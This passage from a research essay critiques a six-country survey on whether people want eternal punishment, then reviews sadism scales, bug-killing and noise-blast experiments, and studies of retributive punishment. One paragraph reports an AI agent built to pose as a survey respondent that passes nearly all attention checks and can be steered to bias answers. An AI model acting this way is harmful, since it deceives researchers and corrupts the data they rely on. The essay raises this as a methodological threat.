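Even the modest correlations may be too high, because people who tend to agree with any statement will endorse hell, absolute truth and their own core principles alike. The correlations use answers to the hell statement alone, without the duration and slider questions that would screen out some of these people. Pooling six countries makes this worse if people in some of them agree more readily with everything, as the jump from about 19 percent to more than 50 percent on the hell statement suggests.

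### Careless answers and rare attitudes

Careless responding, which means answering without reading or thinking, distorts estimates of rare attitudes the most. Suppose that 2 percent of people hold some view, that 5 percent of respondents answer carelessly, and that half of the careless ones tick "agree". Out of 1,000 respondents, 19 agree sincerely and 25 agree by accident. The survey would show 4.4 percent agreement, more than double the true figure, and most of those who agreed wouldn't hold the view. The same carelessness would barely change the estimate for an attitude that half the population holds.

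The combined measure helps, because a careless person has to get past three questions. Take someone who clicks entirely at random. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "Forever" is one of eleven durations, and 100 of the slider's 101 whole-number positions are at 1 percent or higher. His chance of qualifying on any one statement is therefore

3/7 × 1/11 × 100/101 ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percent. A sample made up entirely of random clickers would give 4 percent, so random clicking alone can't produce 11 percent, let alone 25. It would actually hide some of the real supporters. If 30 percent of a sample clicked at random and the survey found 11 percent, the true rate among everyone else would be about 14 percent.

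The calculation assumes that each careless answer is independent of the one before, which is often false. A respondent who always picks the last option strongly agrees with every statement, chooses "Forever" and pushes the slider to 100, so he always qualifies. If such respondents made up 5 percent of the sample, an observed 11 percent would mean a true rate of about 6 percent among the rest. If they made up 11 percent, the true rate could be zero.

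The researchers' filters should catch many of these people. Anyone who pushes both sliders to the top says that 100 percent of people deserve happy lives and 100 percent deserve endless pain, so the 110 percent rule removes him. An attention check that tells people to pick a particular answer will usually remove him too. The filters are less effective against someone who skims everything except the checks, which he reads because failing one may cost him his fee. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that a hurried respondent might read the hell statement as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answer accordingly. Because that person answers against evil on every question, he can look consistent without ever having considered what "forever" means.

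Among American and British respondents, the answers to the three questions were related much more strongly than chance would predict. About 19 percent agreed that we should create hell, and 18 to 19 percent chose "Forever". If about half put the slider at 1 percent or higher, as in the full sample, and the three answers were independent, about 2 percent of people would have met all three conditions. In fact, 11 to 14 percent did. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether a minority holds a coherent view or a minority answered all three questions in the same unthinking way.

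### The argument over the filtered data

OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) is an essay about what would follow if the Chinese Communist Party came to lead in AI. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, remarked that the idea of people deserving eternal divine punishment is far more prominent in the West. Althaus replied in February 2026 with the new survey, in which about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of Americans consistently endorsed such punishment. The survey drew some useful criticism in the same comments.

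OscarD found this troubling and "well above the lizardman constant". Bloggers jokingly use that phrase for the few percent of people who will say yes to anything in a poll, after a survey in which 4 percent of Americans said that lizard people control the world. The comparison is fair for the combined measure, since someone clicking at random would also have about a 4 percent chance of meeting it. But it doesn't account for people whose careless answers consistently lean in one direction.

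Wei Dai then noticed that, according to the supplementary tables, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. He said this was so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as a mix-up in the results or inattentive respondents. Althaus explained that the table covered almost everyone who took part, whether or not they were paying attention. Among Chinese respondents who passed the filters, a quarter said 10 percent or more.

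Wei Dai was only partly satisfied. He argued that if the filters had changed the Chinese figures that much, the Chinese participants must have been less careful on average than the British and Americans, and those who passed were probably still less careful. He has a good point, because a filter that catches most careless people still leaves more of them in a sample that had more to begin with. The gap between China and the United States is only a few points, so a difference in carelessness could explain it.

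He also passed on a suggestion that the researchers use response times to estimate how likely each person was to be careless. Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the survey, answered that they hadn't recorded the time people spent on each question. She could have modelled carelessness as a hidden trait by other means, but she thought that this required assumptions she didn't accept. She pointed out that they had included unobtrusive checks as well as the obvious ones, and that the combined measure was designed so that random answers would rarely meet it. The supplementary materials also report an even stricter version, which requires agreement with both statements about the system. (A random clicker would pass that one less than 2 percent of the time.)

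In the first of two robustness checks, the researchers applied stricter filters and kept only the 748 people who also reported being fluent in the survey's language, gave two proportions that added up to no more than 100 percent, and wrote answers that showed serious engagement. The results were similar, which is mildly reassuring, but the better data gave somewhat less retributive estimates.

In the second check, Harris removed the filters, and the share meeting the combined measure stayed about the same. She offers this as a strength, and it does show that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of whom to exclude. But it also implies that the roughly 1,900 people the filters had excluded met the measure about as often as the 1,084 who passed them. If the excluded people had all clicked at random, about 4 percent of them would have met the measure, and the 11 percent rate among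 the 1,084 would have dropped to about 6.5 percent in the full sample.

Perhaps most of the respondents who failed a check were sincere and made a mistake. Otherwise, inattentive people produce roughly the same rate that the survey reports for attentive ones, so passing the filters doesn't show that someone was paying attention to these questions. The truth is probably in between. The second check rules out random clicking as the explanation, as the arithmetic already had, but patterned carelessness remains possible.

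### Who answers online surveys

Althaus and his co-authors recruited their main American and British samples through Prolific and their samples in the other four countries through Positly. Both are commercial platforms where people volunteer to take surveys for pay, so the samples are opt-in. Pollsters who want to describe a whole population usually draw a random sample instead, so that almost everyone has a known chance of selection.

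Survey volunteers can differ from their compatriots in religious belief. Of the American respondents from Prolific, 39 percent were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in an American sample from Positly, which is much closer to the figure in representative surveys. Online samples in poorer countries have a similar problem. Christianity Today (2023) covered an Ipsos poll in 26 countries, nine of which had majorities who believed in hell. Ipsos warned that its respondents in Turkey and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

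The choice of platform also makes it harder to compare countries. Agreement with single statements jumps between the Prolific countries and the Positly countries, from about 19 percent to more than 50 percent on creating hell. This may partly reflect culture and partly the kind of person who signs up for each site. Translation could also contribute, because words such as "evil" and "deserving" may have different connotations in Urdu or Turkish, even though professionals translated the survey.

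The data from Pakistan are the weakest. Only 13 percent of the people recruited there passed the checks, the lowest rate of the six countries, and those who passed were still inconsistent. If Pakistan supplied a sixth of the 3,082 recruits, about 67 people passed, and about seven of them met the combined measure for creating hell. With so few people, chance alone could put the result anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent, so Pakistan's place in the lower group with the United States and Britain means very little.

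*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter, Pew Research Center, 2024) shows how wrong an opt-in sample can be. In December 2023 an opt-in poll had found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a panel that it recruits at random by mail, 3 percent of that age group agreed. In an earlier test of an opt-in sample, 12 percent of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which hardly anybody has.

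An error of 17 points could account for nearly all the American and British agreement with any single statement about eternal punishment. Those single-statement rates are therefore not very reliable, and the much higher rates from the other four countries are even less so. The combined measure should be more reliable, because a respondent would have to give a false answer three times, rather than once as on the Holocaust question. But the submarine result shows that some people in these samples say yes to almost anything, and the combined measure is least able to exclude them. Prolific screens its participants and may have fewer such people than the panels Pew examined, but nobody has checked by asking a random sample these questions.

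AI-generated answers are a newer threat to online surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person, described in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The agent passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks and cost about five cents per completed survey. Someone paid a dollar or more per survey therefore has a financial reason to let a model answer.

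This undermines the usual filters for careless respondents. An AI agent gives a plausible age, makes its two proportions add up and writes thoughtful free-text comments, so it would pass even the tougher filters that left 748 people. Its effect on the results is harder to predict. Developers train commercial models to avoid endorsing cruelty, so an agent without instructions on how to answer might well reject eternal torture and make the public look kinder than it is. An agent playing a devout or angry character might do the reverse, and Westwood showed that a short instruction is enough to tilt answers in a chosen direction. There is no evidence that such agents took part in the six-country survey, but anyone who repeats it online will need something other than attention checks to rule them out.

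### A better survey

The most valuable improvement would be a random sample, with in-person interviews or at least some way to confirm that each respondent is a real person. The sample would also need to be larger. Estimating a rate near 10 percent to within two percentage points takes about 900 usable respondents per country, or 5,400 across the six countries, which is five times as many as Althaus and his co-authors had.

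Several simple changes to the questionnaire would deal with patterned carelessness. Researchers could show half the respondents the list of durations in reverse, so that "Forever" comes first. If the share choosing it changed sharply, its position in the list would be affecting answers. They could also add opposing statements, such as "Nobody should suffer forever, whatever they have done", and exclude anyone who agrees with both sides. Asking whether respondents have a submarine licence would show how many people in each country say yes to anything, and analysts could then correct the estimates. Recording response times would identify people who agree to eternal torture very quickly, for example within a second and a half.

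The survey needs either finer steps at the bottom of the slider or a different question, such as "How many people now alive deserve this?" That question would distinguish a respondent thinking of a few dozen dictators from one thinking of 80 million people.

The survey should also use vignettes to find out what people mean. Researchers might describe a particular murderer, say that nobody else will ever learn what happens to him, and offer a choice between painless death, a thousand years of pain and endless pain. Since the punishment could not deter anyone and a long finite punishment is available, only somebody who wants the suffering to be endless has a reason to choose the last option. Asking the same people again a month later would show how many had a settled view rather than a passing bad mood.

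OscarD suggested having an AI model conduct follow-up interviews with people who consistently endorse eternal punishment and gently nudge them towards milder views. The interviews would be well worth doing, but the nudging should wait until after them. If a respondent says after being nudged that he never really meant "forever", he may have misread the original question or changed his mind, and the researcher will not know which.

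## Questionnaires and laboratory tests of sadism

In the six-country survey, people with higher sadism scores were somewhat more likely to want hell created. Those scores came from one short questionnaire, and another might have given a different result, because psychologists disagree about what counts as sadism. Some would include hurting people to dominate them, as well as hurting them for enjoyment. *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019), a review of the research, leaves dominance out, partly because someone who hurts people for power may enjoy the power rather than the suffering.

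### Five questionnaires

In each questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with a list of statements, and the researcher averages the ratings. The table compares five of these questionnaires, including the Assessment of Sadistic Personality, which the six-country survey used in a shortened form. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people respond across a questionnaire's statements and normally falls between 0 and 1. Psychologists usually want a value of at least 0.7.

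Most of the alphas come from two studies. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, gave the first two scales to psychology students, and Pineda, Piqueras and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday sadism*, gave Spanish versions of three scales to 2,160 adults. The Assessment of Sadistic Personality had a slightly higher alpha in another Spanish-language study, *The influence of dark personality and pornography on sexual aggression beliefs*. The alpha for the Short Dark Tetrad comes from a German version in Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues' *I Like It Because It Hurts You* (2024).

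| Scale | Sadism items | Sample item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale | 10, mostly about hurting people directly | "Hurting people is exciting" | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies | 7 direct, 5 vicarious | "In video games, I like the realistic blood spurts" | 0.61 direct, 0.71 vicarious |
| Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies | 6 verbal, 5 physical, 7 vicarious | "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others" | 0.80 |
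| Assessment of Sadistic Personality | 9, on pleasure, subjugation and lack of empathy | "Being mean to others can be exciting" | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Short Dark Tetrad | 7, mostly about watching violence | "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" | 0.75 |

Sadism scales differ most in how much they include vicarious sadism, which is enjoyment of suffering that somebody else inflicts or that happens only in a film or a game. Paulhus and colleagues, in *Screening for Dark Personalities*, designed the Short Dark Tetrad to measure sadism alongside narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain). They tried blunt items such as "I like to hurt people" but removed them because the answers reflected psychopathy as well as sadism. They kept items about violent sports, violent films and live fist-fights, which they regard as equally sadistic. That is debatable,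 because a boxing fan who watches for the skill and has never hurt anybody can score high on their sadism scale and close to zero on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale.

Other items have different problems. Foulkes points out that "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", from the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, is about anger. She also points out that nearly everyone knows how to hurt someone with words. A brutal prison guard could truthfully say "I have dominated others using fear", from the Comprehensive Assessment, without having enjoyed it. Foulkes thinks the items on lack of empathy in the Assessment of Sadistic Personality describe psychopathy rather than sadism. But the two traits may occur together. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes research in which emotionally cold people were the most likely to enjoy cruelty.

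*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) tested how far the Comprehensive Assessment measures enjoyment. Almost 380 people read vignettes about emotional harm. Higher scorers were more willing to do something similar (a correlation of 0.37) but took only slightly more pleasure in the vignettes (0.13). That small link disappeared once the researchers accounted for scores on a new scale of sadistic feelings. For vignettes about harm in general, the correlation with pleasure was 0.22, half the correlation with willingness to harm. So a high score on the Comprehensive Assessment seems to be better evidence that someone is willing to be cruel than that they enjoy it.

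Researchers score the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale in different ways. It originally offered two answers, "like me" and "unlike me". *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness* replaced them with seven degrees of agreement. *Everyday Sadism as a Predictor of Rape Myth Acceptance* used four degrees and reversed the scoring, so that lower scores meant more sadism. Anyone who compares averages across studies has to convert them first.

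### Why no scale gives a prevalence

*Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, cites a rate of around 7 percent for everyday sadism among students and adds that the true rate may be higher, since people don't like to admit to cruelty. But any such percentage depends on the cut-off score for calling someone a sadist, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Foulkes describes sadistic traits as continuous, which means no natural gap in the scores separates sadists from other people.

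Most people score near the minimum. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average in Pineda's sample was 0.36 on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, 0.42 on the Assessment of Sadistic Personality and 0.48 on the Comprehensive Assessment. To see what this does to a prevalence estimate, suppose that 1,000 people have these scores:

| Average score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
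| Number of people | 420 | 370 | 140 | 45 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but their mean (0.45) and standard deviation (0.52, a measure of how widely the scores spread) are close to those for the Assessment of Sadistic Personality in the Spanish sample. A common rule in psychology is to call a score unusually high if it is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Here that cutoff is about 1.5, and 70 people (7 percent) reach it. Another reasonable rule is to call people sadists only if they agree with the statements on average, which requires a score of 3. Only seven people (0.7 percent) meet this standard.

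Neither rule is obviously right. The first would classify some people as sadists even in an unusually kind population, because its cutoff falls with the mean. The second would miss a man who strongly agrees that he enjoys hurting people but dislikes violent films and never makes cruel jokes.

Careless responding can also produce high scores. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 4 will average about 2, which is higher than 97 percent of this imaginary sample. If 2 percent of respondents did that, they could account for all 18 people with a score of 2.

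Pineda and colleagues report only average scores, though the share of people who agreed with each statement would be more useful. The averages do limit how large that share can be, because anyone who agrees with an item scores at least 3 on it. The five items about physically hurting people in the Comprehensive Assessment averaged 0.16, so at most about 5 percent of people (0.16 ÷ 3) can have agreed with a typical one. The same calculation gives a maximum of 19 percent for a typical vicarious item and 22 percent for a typical verbal one. The real rates are probably much lower, since people who answer "disagree" rather than "strongly disagree" also raise the average.

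The sample was internet volunteers, 79 percent of them women, and men scored higher. Men averaged 0.26 on the physical items, which raises the ceiling for them to about 9 percent. The gap between the sexes was far larger on the vicarious items, where men averaged 1.01 and women 0.43. A scale with more items about violent entertainment will therefore pick out more people, and more of them will be men.

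Foulkes cites rates for single questions about sexual sadism. In a sample of 367 men aged 40 to 79, 22 percent reported sexual fantasies about causing pain, and in another study 5.5 percent of 1,040 adults had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. Most such behaviour outside prisons is consensual, so these rates are poor evidence of how many people want someone to suffer against their will.

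### Killing bugs and working to hurt a stranger

A questionnaire can only detect cruelty that people admit to. Buckels and colleagues tested whether high scorers would also act cruelly when they had the chance. They told 78 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs and offered them a choice of four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder. Three cups stood next to it, each holding a live pill bug and labeled with its name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie). The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

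Of the 71 students with usable data, 27 percent chose to kill bugs, 27 percent to help kill them, 34 percent to clean toilets and 13 percent to endure ice water. Those who chose to kill had the highest average sadism scores, and each standard deviation increase in sadism roughly doubled the odds of that choice. Students who took on a bug-killing task reported more pleasure afterwards than those who avoided it if they had scored high in sadism, but not if they had scored low.

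More than half the students picked one of the two bug tasks. They can't all have been sadists, since many people would rather crush a pill bug than scrub a toilet. The evidence for sadism is therefore the correlation between the students' choices and their questionnaire scores, and that correlation is fragile. Its p-value was 0.036, meaning that if sadism had nothing to do with the choice, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 4 percent of the time. When the researchers stopped adjusting for sex and fear of bugs, the p-value rose to 0.10, which psychologists don't normally accept as evidence of an effect.

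In a second experiment, 71 other students played a reaction game against an opponent who they thought was in another room. In each round both players chose how loud a blast of white noise the winner could give the loser, from 0 (none) to 10 (90 decibels). The opponent was fictitious and always chose 0, so the students never had anything to retaliate for. Some students could deliver their blast immediately after winning. The rest first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text.

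When students could blast without working for it, the strength of their blasts correlated at 0.57 with sadism and 0.62 with psychopathy. When they had to do the counting first, how often they did it correlated at 0.40 with sadism, 0.22 with psychopathy, and near zero with narcissism and Machiavellianism. Buckels and colleagues conclude that, of these dark personalities, only sadists would work to hurt an innocent person.

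That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. When the analysis included all four traits, the p-value for sadism was 0.08, or 0.14 without adjusting for sex. The group that had to work included only 39 students, far too few to tell a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.22. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly with a larger sample, but researchers have since tested the same idea in other ways.

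### Pleasure during aggression and mood afterwards

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants. In several, participants set the volume and length of a blast of harsh noise that another person would hear through headphones. In another, they decided how much hot sauce to serve to someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits, and they reported more pleasure while being aggressive. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester adds that they were often as harsh to innocent people as to people who had insulted them.

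One of the eight studies comes closest to isolating sadism. The researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. High scorers enjoyed the aggression more than low scorers only when they believed it had hurt, and enjoyed it less than low scorers when they believed it hadn't. This is hard to explain by a liking for loud noises or for winning, and it is better evidence than the bug experiment that high scorers enjoy the victim's pain itself.

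The pleasure did not last, and high scorers soon reported more sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that some sadists may look for another victim to relieve these feelings, though the studies didn't test that. Violent video games may have a different effect. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that high scorers liked a violent game but not non-violent ones, and that their negative mood was lower after violent play. At least some sadistic tastes therefore don't require a real victim, because nobody is hurt in a game.

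Sadistic behaviour depends on circumstances as well as character. In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues report nine studies, some of them experiments, and find that boredom makes sadistic behaviour more likely. They then looked for the same link among 1,038 pupils aged 10 to 18 in *I enjoy hurting my classmates*. That study also used reports from classmates, since people are reluctant to admit to their own cruelty. If boredom can bring out sadism, a questionnaire filled in by someone who is bored may overstate how much he generally wants others to suffer.

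### Destroying other people's money

Economists can study harm without personality questionnaires. In the "joy of destruction" game, two players each receive some money and decide whether to destroy part of the other's. In the version described in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on recent experiments, both start with $10 and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. Someone who cared only about his own earnings would never pay. The players are also anonymous and have done each other no wrong, so they have nothing to punish.

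*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* introduced the game in sessions with 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In one condition, chance also destroyed some of the money, so players couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible for a loss. Players in this condition destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions. Players rarely did so when their partner could see what they had done. The published version (2009) describes the 40 percent as the rate when players have no fear of retaliation.

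Players need not enjoy destroying money, although the title attributes this to pleasure. A player who destroys his partner's money ends up ahead of him, so he may act out of spite or competitiveness. Because the students played repeatedly, some may also have expected their partner to destroy money and retaliated in advance. The 40 percent figure counts decisions rather than people, so a few students who destroyed money at every opportunity would raise it a lot. The game does show that antisocial preferences become much more visible when nobody can trace them, as in an anonymous survey or a secret ballot.

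A field study by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues, described in the Edge essay, suggests that competition is a large part of the explanation. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40 percent of those from poor rangeland burned their partner's money, compared with about 23 percent of those from better land. These figures are shares of people, so they are closer to a prevalence than the Tilburg figure is. But the difference between the two groups is more likely due to poverty than to a greater taste for suffering among herders from poor rangeland.

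The same essay mentions that murders of supposed witches in rural Tanzania double when crops fail. The victims are usually elderly women, and the killers are relatives, who then have one less person to feed. The relatives blame the women for the failed harvest, which makes the killing look like a punishment.

### Sadism and blaming victims

Sassenrath and colleagues investigated whether people who enjoy others' suffering might also describe it as deserved. Participants read vignettes about innocent victims of bullying, online harassment or sexual assault. After each one, they rated statements about their own pleasure, such as "I couldn't resist a little smile", and then rated whether the victim's behavior had partly caused what happened.

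People with higher sadism scores blamed the victims more in all seven samples. The correlation was lowest in the Philippines (0.18) and highest in one of two German samples (0.52); the other samples came from Malaysia, Kenya, Nigeria and a group of British police officers. Psychologists have usually explained victim blaming by *belief in a just world*, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. This belief is easier to keep if the victims must have done something wrong. Accounting for it only reduced the overall link between sadism and victim blaming from 0.37 to 0.36. Higher pleasure and lower sympathy statistically explained much of the link.

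Even people who scored high in sadism did not blame victims very much. In the German sample with the strongest link between sadism and blame, the average blame rating was 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in sadism would be expected to answer about 3.3, which still leans toward disagreement.

Careless answering may also have inflated these correlations. When most people score near the bottom of two scales, someone who clicks at random scores near the middle of both, and so looks both sadistic and inclined to blame victims. If 5 percent of the other German sample were undetected random clickers, they would produce a correlation of about 0.15 even if the two traits were unrelated. The actual correlation was 0.46, so that much carelessness can't account for most of it.

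Another result in the same paper makes the worry more serious. Sassenrath and colleagues had 314 people read about a sexual assault and write down everything they remembered, as if to help the police catch the attacker. People with higher sadism scores remembered less, and so did people who blamed the victim more. The researchers interpret this as unwillingness to make an effort for a victim. But in a follow-up with 776 people, the pattern was the same when the instructions presented the task as a test of memory and intelligence. Perhaps some participants put little effort into the whole survey.

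Their diary study is more convincing, because a careless participant would have had trouble finishing it. For ten days, 273 German speakers answered three short surveys a day about anything bad that had happened to someone else, describing each event in a few sentences. They reported 1,364 misfortunes, from a lost credit card to a miscarriage. People with higher sadism scores again took more pleasure in these events and blamed the victims more. After the researchers accounted for pleasure, sadism had almost no remaining link with blame.

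This fits the idea that people blame victims because they enjoy the suffering, but they may also enjoy the suffering because they blame the victims. A man who has decided that his neighbour brought a misfortune on himself may then feel free to enjoy it. Either way, he takes pleasure in the suffering and has an explanation, which he may sincerely believe, of why the victim was at fault. If someone asks him why a person should suffer, he can talk about what that person did and never mention his pleasure, so a sadistic preference may be expressed as a judgement of desert.

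This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to give weight to desert and none to sadism. A filter for open cruelty would catch "I enjoy hurting people" and let through "he had it coming". But the evidence doesn't support treating every claim about desert as disguised sadism. The overall correlation of 0.37 means that sadism accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in victim blaming, and belief in a just world predicted blame separately in the diary study. The vignettes also concerned innocent people, whereas retributivists claim that the guilty deserve punishment.

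As in the island case, the best way to tell a retributivist from a sadist may be to ask what each wants if the prisoner turns out to be innocent. Harshness towards criminals is a less reliable sign. Sassenrath and colleagues cite research by Trémolière and Djeriouat in which people who enjoyed cruelty were more inclined to excuse people who had caused harm.

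## Experiments on why people punish

Experimenters describe a crime and change one detail at a time to see whether people punish because the criminal deserves it or because they want to prevent crime. Some details matter only to desert, such as whether the criminal's motive was selfish or generous, and some only to prevention, such as how likely he is to offend again. If people give likely and unlikely reoffenders the same sentence, they probably aren't trying to prevent reoffending.

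The chance of detection also matters for prevention, though less obviously. Suppose it takes an expected penalty of one year in prison to deter people from a certain fraud. If the police catch half of the fraudsters, a two-year sentence is enough (1/2 × 2 = 1). If they catch one in ten, the sentence must be ten years. A consistent believer in deterrence should therefore want much longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. Someone who cares only about desert should ignore the chance of detection, because being hard to detect doesn't make a fraud more wicked.

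### Crimes that are hard to detect

*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) tested this on 336 Princeton students. Each student read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. In the less serious versions, a man embezzled from his company, in some cases to help its underpaid factory workers overseas. In the more serious ones, he dumped toxic waste for profit, or embezzled to live lavishly and pay off gambling debts. The researchers also varied either how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, since a sentence can deter other people only if they hear about it.

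| Average severity, 1 to 7 | Less serious wrong | More serious wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect, or little publicity | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Hard to detect, or wide publicity | 4.17 | 5.46 |

A more serious wrong raised the average punishment by about 1.3 points, from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. The details that matter to deterrence raised it by about 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

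In a second experiment, 329 other students clearly noticed how hard the crime was to detect and how much publicity it would get, but didn't adjust their sentences. The researchers then explained both theories to 96 of them and asked for a new sentence based on each. The sentences based on desert were almost the same as the originals (3.7 compared with 3.8). When the students tried to deter crime, they raised the sentence to 4.8, whether or not the crime was hard to detect.

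Some of the students may have wanted to deter crime but thought that deterrence just means more punishment. A follow-up with 138 students makes this less likely, because it required no calculation about the chance of detection. The students sentenced a man for dumping toxic waste and then learned how the crime had changed over the past ten years. Learning that it now did more harm led an extra 21 percent of them to raise the sentence, but learning that it was becoming more common led only an extra 5 percent to do so, and that smaller increase could easily be chance.

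The risk of reoffending is an even simpler test, because the reason to keep a dangerous man locked up is obvious. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reports two experiments, the first with 54 university students. Across the two, the sentences participants chose rose with the seriousness of the crime but not with the risk that the criminal would do it again. The exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour, whom participants did want confined to prevent further harm. People can evidently think about prevention, but they tend to do so when the offender doesn't seem to be to blame.

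People might punish serious crimes more harshly because those crimes are more worth preventing, rather than because the criminal deserves it. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that a true utilitarian would ignore seriousness and consider only how to reduce the number of offences. But a utilitarian who weighs the criminal's suffering against the crimes it prevents should accept a longer sentence to prevent a murder than to prevent a theft. The researchers have a better reply in the versions where the crime was always embezzlement and only the motive changed. Students punished the selfish embezzler more severely than the generous one (4.5 compared with 3.7), although the selfish one, a gambler with debts, may have seemed more likely to steal again. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people don't set sentences by their preventive effect than that they care only about desert.

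### What people want to know before they punish

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, examined what information people look for when deciding on a punishment. In one experiment, described by Jarrett (2006) in *An eye for an eye…*, 42 students could choose five pieces of information about a case. Some of the available information concerned desert, such as how much harm the criminal had done and how far he had intended it. The rest concerned his risk of reoffending or the publicity the crime had attracted. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014), 97 percent chose information about desert first, 64 percent chose it second and 57 percent chose it third. Information about desert also made people more confident in their sentences.

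The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students knew only that a crime had taken place, and even a judge who cared only about prevention would start by asking what the man had done. The later choices are better evidence, and they show a clear but not unanimous preference for desert.

*A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye* (Keller, Oswald, Stucki and colleagues, 2010) repeated the exercise online in Western Europe with a stricter design. The changes strongly affected the overall pattern of choices, but retribution remained the most important motive in all three studies. The samples were small, with 54 to 78 people each, and about 95 percent of one sample were psychology students.

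In *Is It All About Retribution?*, Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig (2020) raise a more serious challenge. They suspected that people seem retributive in experiments because the vignettes describe the crime in detail and leave everything else vague. They wrote three versions of a story about a burglar who steals up to $3,000 from a house. All three had the same basic facts, but one gave more detail about the burglary, another about the burglar, and the third about a neighbourhood worried by rising crime.

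In two experiments with 291 and 366 people, participants chose or rated responses to the burglary. Earlier volunteers had judged how well each response would serve retribution, reform or restrain the burglar, or deter others. The participants' goals changed with the version they read. Twardawski and colleagues conclude that punishment goals are malleable and may depend on how a researcher designs the study. If so, an experiment can show that people respond to desert without showing that it is their main motive outside the laboratory, where a news report might emphasise the burglar's record or his neighbours' fears.

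### Stated reasons and actual sentences

In their third experiment, Carlsmith and colleagues asked 351 students which theory they supported. Most supported both, with average ratings of 5.4 out of 7 for desert and 4.7 for deterrence. The students also advised a company that had discovered an embezzlement but not yet the culprit. They wanted it to put more effort into preventing similar crimes (5.5) than into catching him (4.2). But when the students were told he had been caught and were asked to sentence him, only his motive affected the sentence they chose, and the chance of detection again had no effect.

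This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can want better locks on every door and a fair sentence for each burglar. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, though they hadn't tested it, that people think about prevention when they consider a type of crime and about what the offender deserves when they judge a particular criminal. If this is correct, a developer who asks the public for general principles of punishment will hear more about prevention than one who asks for verdicts on individual cases.

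Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar gap in two nationally representative samples. In the first, 133 people set punishments according to what offenders deserved, but the reasons they gave did not correlate with the punishments. In the second, 125 people considered laws and policies designed to deter. One example was a school that expels any student who breaks its drug rules, whatever the type or amount of the drug. People tended to call such policies fair in the abstract but reject the results in a specific case.

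These samples also help address a weakness of the earlier research, which relied on students at a single elite university. Carlsmith and colleagues had argued that educated people should be *more* likely than others to reason about deterrence, so a broader sample would probably be at least as retributive. The later results fit that prediction, although 133 people is not many. The mismatch between the reasons people give and the sentences they choose also makes it harder to interpret polls that ask supporters of the death penalty for their reasons. Someone who cites deterrence may sincerely believe in it and still support executions mainly for another reason.

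### Paying to punish in secret

Recommending a sentence in a vignette costs nothing, but *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would pay for retribution when it could not deter. The game, run in Zurich, had three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs (about five dollars) to the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by between two and six. The trustee returned none, a quarter or half of one player's share, while a computer decided how much the other player got back. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

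In some rounds the trustee learned from a message whether the punisher had punished him. In others he never found out, and he couldn't work it out from his earnings because he didn't know the multiplier or what the computer had returned. Hidden punishment therefore could not teach him to behave better, and the punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this.

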